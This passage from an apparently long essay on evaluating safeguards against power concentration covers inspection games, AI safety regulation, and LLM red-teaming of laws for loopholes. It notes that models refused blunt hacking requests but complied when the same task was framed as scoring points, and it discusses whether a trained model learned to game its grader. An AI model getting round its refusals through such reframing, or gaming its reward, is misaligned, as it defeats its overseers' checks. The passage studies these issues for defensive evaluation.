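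Their simplest example is a flood plain. A government would rather nobody built houses there, so it says it will not pay for flood defences. But people know that if enough of them build, the government will protect them, so they build. Patents raise the same problem. Once somebody has invented a drug, the public would gain if the government cancelled the patent, but then nobody would invest in the next drug. A cap on AI training could fail like the flood-plain policy. A government might threaten to withdraw any model trained above the cap, and a developer might train one anyway, sell it to hospitals and ministries, and expect the government to back down because withdrawing the model would hurt those users.

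A regulator can make its promise more believable by choosing which developers to inspect through a process others can check, such as a public lottery. The survey *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) presents announced commitment of this kind as a natural fit for inspections. A legislature can also write the inspection rate into law and fund the inspections in advance.

The form of the budget matters too. In von Stengel's game, the inspector has a fixed number of visits to spread over a longer period, and the other side can count them. Suppose our regulator can afford exactly one inspection in four quarters, and the developer has one profitable breach to make. With the original payoffs, the regulator's best plan is to inspect with a chance of 1/8 in the first quarter and, if it has not yet inspected, 1/7 in the second, 1/6 in the third, and for certain in the last. The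 developer complies until the inspection has happened and then breaks the cap if any quarter remains, which gives it an opening 37.5% of the time. A separate lottery each quarter, with slightly more than a 20% chance of inspection, would deter every breach, because the developer could never be sure that the inspections were over. It would also need fewer inspections on average, slightly more than 0.8 a year instead of one. But the legislature has to be willing to pay for four inspections in an unlucky year.

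None of this binds somebody who can cancel the lottery or dismiss the inspectors.

### Model developers and the firms that build on them

For many AI products, one firm trains a general-purpose model and another adapts it for a particular use, such as summarising doctors' notes. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) examine what happens when a regulator sets minimum safety standards for one or both firms.

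The regulator first announces the standards. The model developer then decides how much to invest in performance and in safety. The specialist firm sees the result, improves performance, safety or both, and sells the product. The two firms divide the revenue in fixed shares. Either can pull out, in which case neither earns anything. Laufer and colleagues solve the game backwards by working out how the specialist would respond to anything the developer might do, then finding the developer's best choice given those responses.

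In their main example, revenue equals performance plus safety, the firms share it equally, and each investment costs the square of its size. A firm that adds *s* units of safety gets *s*/2 in revenue and pays *s*², so its profit is highest when it adds 0.25. Without regulation, each firm adds that much, and the finished product has a safety level of 0.5.

Requiring the finished product to reach a safety level of 0.4 lowers its safety from 0.5 to 0.4, because the developer then earns more by not investing in safety. If the developer keeps adding 0.25, its profit from safety is 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.25², or 0.1875. Without the rule, it would make only 0.125 by adding nothing, since the specialist would add just 0.25. With the rule, the specialist would have to supply the whole 0.4, and the developer would get half the revenue, or 0.2, at no cost.

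The formulas give these results for several rules. Profits include what each firm earns from performance.

| Minimum safety level | Safety of the finished product | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 0.4 for the finished product | 0.4 | 0.388 | 0.228 |
| 0.6 for the finished product | 0.6 | 0.488 | 0.128 |
| 0.4 for the developer's model | 0.65 | 0.353 | 0.450 |
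| 0.5 for the model and 1 for the finished product | 1 | 0.438 | 0.438 |

The same standard of 0.4 lowers safety when it applies to the specialist and raises it when it applies to the developer. In general, a rule backfires only if it is weak, meaning that it requires no more safety than the firms would have provided without it. In this example, rules on the specialist backfire when the safety level they require of the finished product is between 0.375 and 0.5. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule on the specialist alone will backfire whenever costs have this quadratic form and improving performance does not make safety work too expensive, so that both firms would invest in performance and safety without regulation. Letting the firms bargain over their shares of the revenue did not prevent backfiring, which occurred under each of three bargaining rules in a set of nearly 50,000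 simulated games.

In the last row of the table, both firms end up richer even though the rule only takes options away from them. Each firm pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half of the revenue, so each invests too little and would like the other to do more. They could agree to invest more, but the specialist moves last and would gain by breaking the agreement. The developer knows this and holds back too. A standard that binds both firms acts as a commitment device by making the agreement enforceable. Laufer and colleagues prove that standards slightly above what the firms would do unregulated raise both profits, provided that the costs of safety and performance do not affect each other too strongly in either direction. Much stricter standards can drive a firm out.

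They acknowledge that most of the analysis covers one developer and one specialist, and they leave open how competition would change the results. They show that rules can backfire, but not how large the effect would be. In their model, safety is a single number that the specialist can only increase, although other researchers have found that adapting an AI model can undo some of its safety training. Laufer wrote in Fast Company's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (2026) that the model does not measure any existing law or show whether governments should use audits, liability or taxes. A regulator would also find it hard to tell whether a standard was weak, because it would need to know what firms would have done without the standard.

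The 0.6 rule makes the product safer, but it also raises the developer's share of the combined profit in the table from half to nearly four-fifths. Laufer and colleagues do not discuss this result in terms of AI-driven power shifts, but it suggests that a safety rule aimed only at the firms that use AI could strengthen the few companies that make it.

### More than one equilibrium

The inspection game has one equilibrium, but many games have several, and the mathematics may not show which one will occur. For example, two commanders might receive an unlawful order to use military AI against a parliament. If both refuse, the coup fails and each gains 5. A commander who refuses alone loses 20, and one who obeys neither gains nor loses. Both refusing and both obeying are equilibria, because each commander does best by matching the other's choice. A commander needs to be more than 80% sure that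 the other will refuse before refusing is worthwhile.

An evaluator who reported only the good equilibrium would greatly overrate divided command. It is safer to find all the equilibria and report both the best and the worst. History and realistic exercises can then help show which is more likely. Tsebelis points out that players in such games want to coordinate, so they will use a common signal if there is one. A government can therefore try to arrange such a signal in advance. If a court could declare an order unlawful in a message that reached every commander at once, each would have more reason to expect the others to refuse.

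### Wrong payoffs

Suppose the evaluator estimates that breaking the cap is worth 10 to the developer, when it is actually worth 30. If the regulator has committed to inspecting slightly more than 20% of the time, a breach earns the developer almost 16 on average. The developer therefore breaks the cap every time, although the evaluator predicted that it never would.

When a small change in a payoff can reverse the answer, an evaluator should test a range of values and prefer a policy that works across most of that range. For example, a regulator that inspects half the time deters any breach worth less than 40. It loses 1 on average, which is more than it would lose under the ideal policy but half of what it would lose without any commitment.

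Evaluators can also estimate payoffs from behaviour. If a regulator inspects 20% of developers at random, finds breaches in a quarter of the inspections, and imposes a known penalty of 40, the formulas imply that a breach is worth 10 to a developer and that catching one is worth four times what an inspection costs. The evaluator needs at least one figure from outside the model, such as the penalty, because doubling every payoff would leave behaviour unchanged, and the observed rates therefore give only ratios. This method also assumes that the actors had reached the equilibrium and that the model correctly describes the game they were playing.

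For larger models, a computer can do the fitting. Evans, Ganesh and colleagues (2025), in *ADAGE*, describe a general method for simulations with two layers. Simulated people or firms learn how to behave in the inner layer, while an outer layer adjusts the model's unknown numbers until the simulated results match a real series, such as market prices. The outer layer earns a reward of

−|*m* − *φ*|,

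where *m* is the simulated result and *φ* the real one, so it does best when the two agree. Several sets of payoffs may fit equally well, however, especially with data on only a handful of AI developers. Somebody fitting such a model should keep all of them and check whether they recommend the same policy.

### Moves the model leaves out

An extended version of the inspection game lets the developer spend 4 on a campaign that has an even chance of persuading legislators to end inspections. If the campaign succeeds, the developer can break the cap safely and gain 10, so the campaign is worth 5 on average, more than it costs. The original model predicted that commitment would end breaches, but in the extended version the developer breaks the cap half the time. Raising the penalty to 90 doesn't help, because nobody imposes a penalty once inspections have ended.

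Tsebelis argued that the penalty result still holds when each side has more than two moves, with criminals choosing among many crimes and the police dividing their time among those crimes. But these extra moves don't let the criminals change the rules, for example by abolishing the police. The workers in the AI Economist and the firms in He's simulation cannot change the rules either.

The best remedy is to add a first stage in which actors compete over the rule, followed by a second in which they live under whatever rule survives. Tsebelis suggests such a two-stage game for organisations whose managers choose the penalties before the staff decide whether to obey. An evaluator can solve the game backwards, using the second stage to find the *V* in the survival condition and then using that condition to determine whether an actor would attack the rule in the first stage. In the example, the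 regulator would be safe from the campaign if the campaign's chance of success were below 40% or its cost above 5. A law that took two separate votes to repeal might meet either condition.

Past cases can suggest other moves, such as relocating abroad, splitting a company or appointing friendly inspectors. The list will still be incomplete, so an evaluator should describe the result as the equilibrium among the moves considered.

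### Actors who have not reached equilibrium

People take time to find their best responses, and some never do. Tsebelis saw indirect support for the penalty result in the lack of clear evidence that harsher sentences reduce crime, but crime statistics are too messy to settle the question. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, tested the result in a laboratory in Leipzig. They had 196 people play an inspection game for money, in which some could steal from one another and others could pay to inspect them. Everyone played 15 rounds with a low penalty and 15 with a high one, and the order varied between participants.

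At equilibrium, the higher penalty should have cut inspections from 83% to 20% and left theft at 50%. Instead it reduced both, and inspections fell by less than predicted. Rauhut and Junker then simulated players who misread what others were doing or chose partly at random. They concluded that the participants did both, and that punishment deters crime because people are not perfectly strategic. A large AI company can probably reason further ahead than volunteers who have 15 rounds to learn. But a regulator may be slow to cut inspections, and in that case higher penalties could reduce breaches for years.

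Actors who keep adjusting may also never settle. Ishikawa and Fontanari study large groups of citizens and inspectors who copy more successful members of their own group. In the example's terms, breaches rise whenever inspections are below 20%, and inspections rise whenever breaches are above 25%. The two rates cycle around the equilibrium without reaching it. An evaluator who measured the breach rate in one year could find it much higher or lower than 25%, even if the payoffs in the model were correct.

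In smaller groups, chance eventually pushes everyone to the same choice, and the size of the penalty matters again. Crime was likely to die out when penalties were high or barely larger than the gain from crime, and least likely to die out under middling penalties. If inspectors were extremely few, the penalty did not matter, and the outcome depended on how common crime was at the start. The outcome was worse when crime started below the 25% mark, because inspectors found too little to justify their work and all gave up, after which everyone turned to crime. This result depends partly on the assumption that people only copy one another, which means inspection cannot resume once the last inspector stops. A real regulator could start again after the first scandal. Still, the warning that inspection may lapse when crime is low seems sound, and it supports fixing inspection rates in law.

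Constantly updating a policy does not solve the problem of people adapting to it. Kydland and Prescott describe a government that estimates how people behave, chooses the best policy for that behaviour, and then estimates again because people have responded. In most of their examples, the process settled on a worse policy than a fixed rule would have given. In some, it never settled, and the government's attempts to stabilise the economy made it less stable.

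Simulations with learning agents can show how actors reach an equilibrium as well as the equilibrium itself. Evans and colleagues generalise the two-layer design of the AI Economist into a leader-follower game. In a test on tax policy, a simulated government set the level and steepness of taxes on income and assets, while households chose how much to work and save. The learned taxes produced much higher welfare than having no taxes, but that is a weak baseline, and the households could not hide or move their assets.

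Evans and colleagues say that their agents only approximate an equilibrium, and that convergence is certain only when the payoffs have a strong mathematical structure. An evaluator can check the approximation by freezing all but one agent and training that one for longer. If that agent finds a much better strategy, the others were not facing its best response, and the safeguard's score is too high or too low. Repeating the simulation from different starting points can also reveal cycles or additional equilibria.

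Learning agents are most convincing as models of actors who can practise, as companies do with taxes that fall due every year. For one-off decisions, such as a commander's choice whether to join a coup, exercises with people who hold those posts would probably be a better guide than an agent that has played the game a million times.

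## Using people and AI agents to search for weaknesses

An equilibrium model can include only the moves its author thought of. Red-teaming, a practice from the armed forces and computer security, is a way to look for moves the author missed. The organiser asks people or AI systems (red-team agents) to defeat a safeguard and lets them work out how.

Searching for weaknesses can uncover ways around a safeguard, but it doesn't measure how often actors would use them. Suppose a red team finds a way to escape a tax that would save a company $3 million but cost $5 million in lawyers and reorganisation. No company would use it, because it would lose money. To check whether a discovered move would be worth making, an evaluator can add it to the list of moves in an equilibrium model and see whether it is ever a best response.

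### The steps of a search

The table shows the steps for an invented cap on market share.

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Set a goal | Control more than half of the market without breaking the rule |
| Set a budget | 60 attempts by an AI agent, or a week's work by two lawyers |
| Supply the text of the rule | "No company may hold more than 30% of the market for AI services" |
| Judge each plan | A competition lawyer decides whether it obeys the text and reaches the goal |
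| Repair the rule | Count companies under common control as one |
| Try again | The red team reads the repaired rule and looks for another way |

Evaluators should base the searchers' goal on the safeguard's purpose, because a plan that obeys the text is a weakness only if it defeats that purpose. They should also test how each repair affects honest companies, since a rule could close every loophole by banning all business.

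*Posting Through the Singularity* (Shapiro, 2026) compares the search for loopholes with the model checkers that Microsoft began using to find faults in device drivers before release. Unlike a driver fault, which crashes the computer on its own, a legal loophole works only if a court allows it.

### Training models on old rules

Liu, Mou and colleagues automated the whole loop in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026). They built 72 simulated rule systems. Thirty-two came from real regulations, on subjects such as drug patents and bankruptcy, that authorities had amended after people exploited them. The team removed the amendments and kept them as an answer key. Another 20 were invented regulations with planted loopholes, and the last 20 moved the same loopholes to fictional worlds, such as a magical academy.

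The model in training was a version of Qwen3, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It read the rule, a list of outcomes that earned or lost points, and every repair so far. Its instructions were to score highly, with no mention of loopholes. It wrote a plan in ordinary language, and a second model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, acted as the simulator. The simulator matched the plan to a hidden list of possible actions, worked out the consequences and counted the points. A plan that broke a repair earned no reward. Any other plan earned

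*R* = *η* + *q*,

where *q* runs from 0 to 1 and ranks the plan's points against those of other plans in the same batch. The value of *η* is 1 if the plan beat the best score so far and 0.5 if it did not. Whenever a plan succeeded in exploiting the rule, the system wrote a repair and added it to the text. Each rule system got ten rounds of six attempts.

Liu and colleagues compared this training with three ways of spending the same 60 attempts on an untrained model.

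| Method | Known loopholes found, real regulations | Plans that matched a known loophole, real regulations | Planted loopholes found, fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training by reinforcement learning | 61% | 91% | 52% |
| 60 attempts at once, no repairs | 54% | 84% | 61% |
| Repeated prompting with the repairs added | 43% | 79% | 51% |
| Combining and altering the best plans | 53% | 79% | 59% |

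On the real regulations, training did only 7 or 8 percentage points better than asking the model 60 times without training, and on the fictional ones it did worse, so most of the ability was already in the model. Training on many rule systems may still teach a more general skill. The best version trained on the real regulations beat training directly on the fictional ones by more than 15 points on both fictional sets, although picking the best version makes the result look stronger.

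Making the penalties 20 times larger delayed the first success but barely changed how many loopholes the model eventually found. The team continued for 100 rounds in five of the rule systems, and the model found 12 to 65 distinct loopholes in each. Many repairs had fixed a symptom but not its cause, so later plans often used the same mechanism as earlier ones but borrowed the wording of the repairs.

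The search was limited because the simulator could award points only for actions on the list its designers had written. If a plan relied on a move they had not foreseen at all, it would have earned no points for that move.

### Tax schemes

Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, worked with real law and used a tax expert as the judge. They reconstructed 36 known American schemes from public sources, mostly the tax authority's list of abusive transactions. Each scheme took at least nine hours of expert time.

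In the hardest test, a model received the taxpayer's starting position, the goal and extracts from the relevant law, and had to produce a complete scheme. The expert gave the top grade to any plan that worked under the law supplied and made commercial sense, even if it differed from the known scheme. OpenAI's o1-preview earned that grade in 11 of 36 cases and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 in 7. In an easier test, newer models had to fill in one missing step of a known scheme, and the best did so correctly slightly more than half the time.

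One of o1-preview's 11 successes appeared to be entirely new. *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2025), by the same team, calls the scheme "probably a loser in court" but still "a wake-up call". This is compatible with counting it as a success, since a scheme can work on the extracts supplied and fail once a judge considers the rest of the law.

Models have improved a great deal since. In Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench*, a test of tax research, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88% on calculations and 79% on analysing a client's facts, but the benchmark does not test whether models can devise new schemes. More direct evidence comes from *AIs Hacking the Law* (Schneier, 2026), which quotes researchers who used language models to find many vulnerabilities in German law, none of them previously recorded as far as the researchers knew. This result does not include a count of failed attempts, so it can't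 be compared with the earlier 11 out of 36, but it suggests that finding new loopholes is no longer rare.

### Red-teaming the EU AI Act

People can do the same work without a simulator. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, read the EU's AI Act as an adversary would and sorted the likely responses of AI companies. They were interested in "avoision", a term for conduct on the line between avoidance and evasion. A move had to pass three tests to qualify:

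1. It complies with the letter of the law.
2. It runs against the law's purpose.
3. It makes economic sense for the company.

The third test rules out clever moves that nobody would bother to make, which is part of what an equilibrium model does formally. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some systems, while the heaviest fines reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue. A company facing both has good reason to follow the wording of the rules while avoiding the compliance costs.

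| Tier | What the company tries to do | Precedent from another field |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Stay outside the law altogether | Seed producers altered crops with radiation and chemicals, which EU rules on genetic modification did not cover |
| Exemptions | Qualify for an exception, such as the one for research | Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for science |
| Categories | Fall into a class with lighter duties | Chrysler designed a car to count as a light truck, which faced looser environmental rules |

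The third tier includes ways of staying below the Act's compute threshold. Yew and colleagues also suggest fixes, such as risk assessments by independent third parties and technical standards that define what counts as open-source AI.

Because the Act was so new, they had seen few of the moves in practice and inferred most of them from precedents like these. Courts had not yet interpreted the Act, and some of the moves may fail when they do. Relying on precedent keeps the list realistic, but it will tend to miss anything that AI companies can do and car makers could not.

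Yew and colleagues deliberately left out lobbying, and the taxpayers and simulated actors in the other two studies cannot change the rules either. *Legal Zero-Days as a Novel Security Risk for AI Agents* (Diakopoulos, 2026) describes another benchmark, by Sadler and Sherburn, for newly discovered legal flaws that do damage before courts or legislators can respond. The benchmark excludes disruption from inside the legal system, such as executive action. These limits are sensible for a study of legal texts, but they leave out most ways of changing the rules.

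### War games and tabletop exercises

Exercises with human players can include rule-changing, because a player can threaten a judge or dismiss an inspector without anyone programming that option. In a tabletop exercise, small groups discuss how to handle a difficult scenario under time pressure. Borchers et al. (2026), in *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises*, note that such exercises are much easier to run than technical simulations and suit people in non-technical jobs. A war game adds opposing sides and a referee who decides what happens when their plans conflict.

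*Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (2026) sets out a design that would suit many safeguards. Participants face an AI-run influence campaign that unfolds in stages. At each stage they choose a response, state how confident they are and say what would change their minds. The organisers compare groups that use three methods of analysis, and score the quality of their decisions instead of the accuracy of any forecast. An evaluator could test divided command over military AI by giving the same unlawful order to groups with and without this safeguard, and counting how often somebody stops the operation.

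In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the future of AI, players run governments and AI companies. Facilitators who had overseen 43 games reported in 2024 that players often reached international agreements, which then came under strain. The games are useful for spotting problems that a treaty would have to survive, but the players knew it was a game and the facilitators had designed its world.

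Organisers can also spoil an exercise by overriding results they dislike. In the US military's Millennium Challenge of 2002, the retired general who played the enemy sank much of the American fleet in a surprise attack. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what the enemy could do, and the American side went on to win.

The best-known evidence that role-play can predict decisions comes from a 2002 study by Kesten Green, which used six real disputes, including a nurses' pay claim, disguised so that participants would not recognise them. Game theorists picked the actual outcome 37% of the time and people using unaided judgement 28%, while groups who acted out the roles reached it 64% of the time. These results are a good reason to use role-play alongside equilibrium models, especially for bargaining between a regulator and a company. They are weaker evidence about coups, because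 students in a role-play cannot feel stakes that high. Green's participants also chose from a short list of outcomes, whereas safeguards need red-teaming mainly because nobody has a full list of the ways they could fail.

### Errors by the judge

After a search produces candidate exploits, someone has to decide which ones work. Liu and colleagues used a language model to judge whether a plan exploited the same loophole that a historical amendment had closed. Its judgments matched the human labels on 93 of 100 sampled plan-amendment pairs. The two human annotators had agreed on only 83 of those pairs before a third settled the differences, so the task is hard even for people.

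Small errors can still add up, because the study counts a loophole as found if even one plan matches it. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts 2% of non-matching pairs, its errors are independent, and the model has written 30 plans. The judge would then have about a 45% chance of crediting the model with any given loophole that none of the plans exploits. Broad plans add to the problem. One plan about airline tickets matched nine of ten later rule changes, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their judge may give broad strategies too much credit.

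The trained model might also have learned to produce plans that score well in the simulator without exploiting the rule. To check, the team showed the model pairs of plans and asked which would score higher. It was right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. This is reassuring but not conclusive, since training can shape a model's behavior without enabling it to explain or predict what its grader rewards.

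In the tax study, the models often accepted deliberate errors. Blair-Stanek and colleagues altered one step in each of the 36 schemes so that it could not work, then asked the models whether it was at least legally arguable. An expert would have rejected all of them. OpenAI's o3 accepted 12, Gemini 2.5 accepted 14 and Claude 4 accepted 20. When the models graded complete schemes on the expert's scale, their grades correlated only weakly to moderately with the expert's (0.30 to 0.48).

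Even an error rate like o3's would produce too many false positives for experts to check in a large search. If an agent proposes 1,000 schemes and ten of them work, a judge that accepts those ten and a third of the rest will leave 340 for an expert to check. At nine hours each, finding the ten would take about 3,000 hours. Newer models are probably better judges, but checking schemes may well continue to take more work than generating them.

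A logic program can do part of the checking. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) recommends having a language model translate a statute into formal rules, which a program then tests for contradictions. GPT-4o, an older model, struggled to find a known inconsistency in the US tax code without expert help, but did better when pointed to it. Formal checks work well for thresholds and definitions, but not for words like "reasonable", whose meaning only a court can settle. The researchers whom Schneier quotes think that courts stop most legal exploits through interpretation. A reviewer that reads only the text will therefore report many weaknesses that could not be exploited once a court had interpreted the law.

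War-game designers have worried about referees for decades, and *Thumb on the scale* (2026) applies their practices to tests that AI systems grade. A second referee who doesn't know which side the organisers favour would be an easy precaution in either setting.

### Memory and discovery

Liu and colleagues took their historical loopholes from news reports, forums and policy documents, so the model had probably read about some of them in training. In the drug-patent case, its plans led to repairs in the same order as the American reforms of 2003 and 2013, followed by changes that legislators had proposed but not enacted. The team treats this as evidence of novelty, but a model that had read about the reforms and proposals might produce the same sequence from memory.

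The fictional worlds are a better control because they contain the same planted loopholes as the invented regulations, without the familiar institutions. If the model had been relying on memories of real institutions, it should have found fewer loopholes in the fictional worlds. But the trained model found 52% of the loopholes in each set, and the 60 untrained attempts found more in the fictional set (61%) than in the realistic one (44%). However, the planted loopholes belonged to ten types already described in research on badly designed rules. The result therefore shows that models can recognise a familiar kind of flaw in an unfamiliar setting, which is valuable to a regulator, but it doesn't show that they can invent a new kind.

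Blair-Stanek and colleagues argue that memory played little part in their results, because the models did badly even though the sources were public. That seems right about the details of the schemes. But a taxpayer's adviser has to find the provisions a scheme relies on, in documents that can run to hundreds of pages, whereas the prompts included only the relevant excerpts, which made the task easier.

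Statistical corrections do not reveal whether a search used information about the future. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) tested trading strategies that language models had discovered. Once the evaluation accounted for how many strategies the models had tried, none was distinguishable from luck. Yet a planted strategy that used future prices easily passed the same check. A search for legal loopholes therefore needs a design that keeps such information out, for example by testing the model on a rule that legislators wrote after the model's training ended. The evaluator would record the model's predictions and later compare them with what companies did.

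### What an unsuccessful search proves

Like any adaptive attack, a search for loopholes can miss some, so a rule may be weaker than the results suggest. A search that finds nothing is more reassuring if it included more attempts. Suppose each attempt has an independent 1% chance of finding a certain loophole. Testers who make 60 attempts have a 55% chance of missing it, while a company that makes 1,000 will almost certainly find it.

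Evaluators can measure how good a search is by running it on rules with known weaknesses. The best method in Liu and colleagues' study found about 60% of the known loopholes in real regulations. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is an 80% chance that a new rule has one serious loophole, and a search with that success rate finds nothing. The chance of a loophole falls only to

(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2) ≈ 62%.

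The evaluator should still expect a loophole. The true figure may be higher, because a search that does well at finding well-known old loopholes could do worse on a rule nobody has yet tried to exploit.

An evaluator can also use two teams that work separately to estimate how many weaknesses both have missed. Suppose one team finds 20 weaknesses and the other finds 15, with 10 in common. The second team found half of the first team's weaknesses, which suggests that it finds about half of all there are. The total would then be about 30, of which the teams have found 25. This method fails if the teams tend to miss the same weaknesses, as two copies of one model would. Their lists would overlap heavily, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that little remained to be found.

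### Whether simulated actors behave like real ones

A red-team agent that only looks for weaknesses does not have to resemble a real company, because a loophole that works is a weakness however the agent thought of it. Simulated actors do need to resemble real ones when evaluators use them to estimate how many people would exploit a weakness or how a crisis would unfold.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Law in Silico*, gave 10,000 language-model agents profiles drawn from the statistics of four countries and placed each agent in a tempting situation, such as a fight in a bar. In one developed country, the recorded assault rate was 0.26%. Assault was chosen by 0.25% of agents using Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and 12% of agents using Meta's Llama 3.3 with the same kinds of profile. Across the four countries, Llama's figure ranged from 7% to 41%, while no recorded rate exceeded 0.3%.

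Even Qwen's close match is hard to interpret, because the real figure is the number of recorded assaults per person and the simulated one is the share of agents who attack somebody in a single bar fight. There is no obvious reason the two should be equal. But the agents committed fewer crimes when told to expect heavier punishment, so such simulations may predict the direction of a response better than its size.

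*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put leading models in charge of fictional states in nuclear crises and found systematic differences in their strategies. It leaves open how closely the models imitate human strategic reasoning. An evaluator who simulates a general's response to an unlawful order should at least repeat the simulation with several models and distrust any conclusion that depends on which one plays the general.

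*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes a more modest use of simulation. The researchers spent about 16 months with a university's emergency team and built a simulation of a graduation ceremony with 13,000 agents. The team used it to improve volunteer training, evacuation procedures and infrastructure planning, not to forecast an emergency. Officials came to trust the simulation because it began with scenarios they could check. For a simulation that tests a safeguard, that would mean first reproducing the response to a past tax change or export control.

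### Who should hold the results

A list of weaknesses is as useful for exploiting them as for repairing them. Liu and colleagues withheld detailed plans that could work against current rules. Blair-Stanek and colleagues published five of their 36 schemes. They shared all 36 with researchers at the US tax authority and offer the unpublished ones only to researchers who agree to conditions. The researchers in Germany published only weaknesses they thought would not cause serious harm. Yew and colleagues published their whole taxonomy to inform enforcement and reform.

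Keeping the findings secret gives only temporary protection, because the method is easy to copy. Liu and colleagues used an open model and released their code. Models often refused when asked bluntly to hack a system, but almost never refused when asked to score as many points as possible under the same rules. A large company or a head of government could run such a search in secret, and heads of government may get more help from models than their critics do. *PowerBench* (2026) measures how much models assist users who want to shift power, including whether their response depends on who is asking.

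Security researchers often give a software company about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. A legislature may need years, which makes early publication more dangerous. Permanent secrecy is risky too, because legislators feel little pressure to fix a problem that voters have never heard of.

A tax authority is a natural recipient for reports of tax loopholes because it wants the revenue. It is much harder to decide who should receive reports of weaknesses in the limits on a head of government, because an agency that answers to that leader might share them with the leader. A legislative committee with opposition members would be safer, perhaps together with an independent auditor so that neither could suppress the findings alone, though each additional recipient increases the risk of a leak. Searching before a rule takes effect avoids much of this problem, because the drafters can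 still change the text and nobody can yet exploit it.

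## How much adaptation an evaluation should assume

An evaluator who has modelled the likely responses to a safeguard and searched it for weaknesses may get two very different scores. The first measures how well the safeguard would work if actors respond as predicted, and the second measures how well it would work against the most damaging response anyone has found. A government's choice of safeguard can depend on which score it uses.

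### Expected and worst-case responses

Let *S*(*d*, *a*) be how well safeguard *d* works if an actor does *a*. An economist works out the actor's best response *b* and reports

*S*(*d*, *b*).

A security tester reports

min *S*(*d*, *a*), over all *a* in *A*(*B*),

where *A*(*B*) is again the set of actions that the threat model allows within a budget *B*. If that set includes the best response, the tester's score can never be higher than the economist's.

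When the invented firm faces a 30% tax, its best response costs it 21 in tax and shifting costs combined, and leaves the government with 12. The worst response for the government is for the firm to shift all its profit abroad, which leaves the government with nothing but costs the firm 25. The tester's score of zero therefore depends on the firm paying 4 more than it has to.

The two standards give the same result when the actor gains exactly what the safeguard loses. This is nearly true of a plotter who wants to seize the government, because the safeguard exists to prevent that. A company that avoids a tax only wants to keep its money, so it will leave the tax partly working if that is cheaper.

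### The case for assuming the worst

Economists can often rely on averages because they study large populations. Suppose 1% of firms would find a loophole that lets them avoid all tax. In an industry of 10,000 similar firms, the government loses about 1% of the industry's tax revenue. In an industry of three equally profitable firms, the average loss is still 1%, but the government will probably lose nothing, and a single discovery would cost it a third of the revenue. The 1% figure is also probably too low for leading AI companies, which can pay people and AI agents to search for loopholes.

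Some losses would also be hard to reverse. A government can change a tax rate the next year if it overestimated the tax's effect, but it may not get another chance after overestimating its protection against a coup. The law professor Daniel Farber warns that leaving such outcomes out of an analysis because nobody can reliably estimate their probability could seriously skew the results.

*Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) examines when regulators should follow the maximin rule, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher John Rawls thought the rule made most sense under three conditions: nobody can assign reliable probabilities, the chooser cares little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options could end in something unacceptable. Requiring two people to authorise any large use of military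 AI fits these conditions fairly well because a country would give up little by doing so, but a ban on all large training runs does not, because the country would give up a great deal.

Sunstein thinks regulators rarely face complete ignorance and can rarely take precautions without giving something up. When they cannot assign probabilities, they can still ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what they would lose by guarding against it. Precautions can also create new risks, as a register of AI chips would.

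### Limits of the security analogy

Some security researchers object to worst-case thinking even in their own field. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, notes that most of the internet's two billion users ignored most security advice and escaped regular harm. If attackers used every available weakness, nearly everyone would have been hacked. Herley's explanation is that criminals who want money must profit on average, after paying for failed attempts, finding victims and turning access into cash. Even a stolen bank password is worth little, because banks reverse fraudulent transfers once they notice them.

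In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Herley gives the example of a user whose password is their dog's name. A thief who knows the name might get into the account, but learning the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the accounts are worth. Herley adds that a standard that counts every weakness as total failure gives defenders no way to set priorities.

Herley accepts the worst-case standard for high-assurance settings, and part of the argument against it does not apply to power shifts. A careless internet user is safe partly because criminals have many other targets, whereas a company that wants to escape a tax knows which law to attack. The points about cost and reversal do apply, as does the point that failed attempts can have consequences.

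Suppose each attempt to defeat a safeguard succeeds with probability *p*, and each failure leads to the actor being stopped for good with probability *q*. The chance that the actor ever succeeds is

*p* / [*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*].

If *p* is 10% and failure has no consequences, an actor who keeps trying will eventually succeed. If half of all failures end the actor's career, the chance of ever succeeding is only 18%. A general who leads a failed coup rarely gets to lead another, but a company whose lobbying fails can try again next year. In this respect, the security standard suits campaigns for repeal better than it suits coups. It also suits the private search for loopholes, where failed attempts have almost no consequences for a company.

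Unlike software, a law can also become more protective after someone attacks it. A court may reject a scheme that obeys the text but defeats its purpose, and a legislature can close the gap. If the repair takes about a year, as it did after Nvidia redesigned its chips, an evaluator should count a year of lost protection rather than a permanent failure. This reasoning fails if the actor disables the people who would make the repair, as when a leader packs the court.

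Evaluators could use an intermediate standard and assume the worst response that an actor might plausibly find worthwhile. Suppose an evaluator of the 30% tax is unsure how easily the firm can shift profits, and thinks *k* is between 2 and 3. If *k* is 3, the firm would shift 90% of its profit and the government would collect 3. This is much less than the 12 it would collect if *k* were 2, but the estimate doesn't assume that the firm would act against its own interests.

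### Choosing between safeguards with minimax regret

The table gives invented scores for how much three safeguards would reduce the concentration of power.

| | No adaptation | Expected adaptation | Worst-case adaptation |
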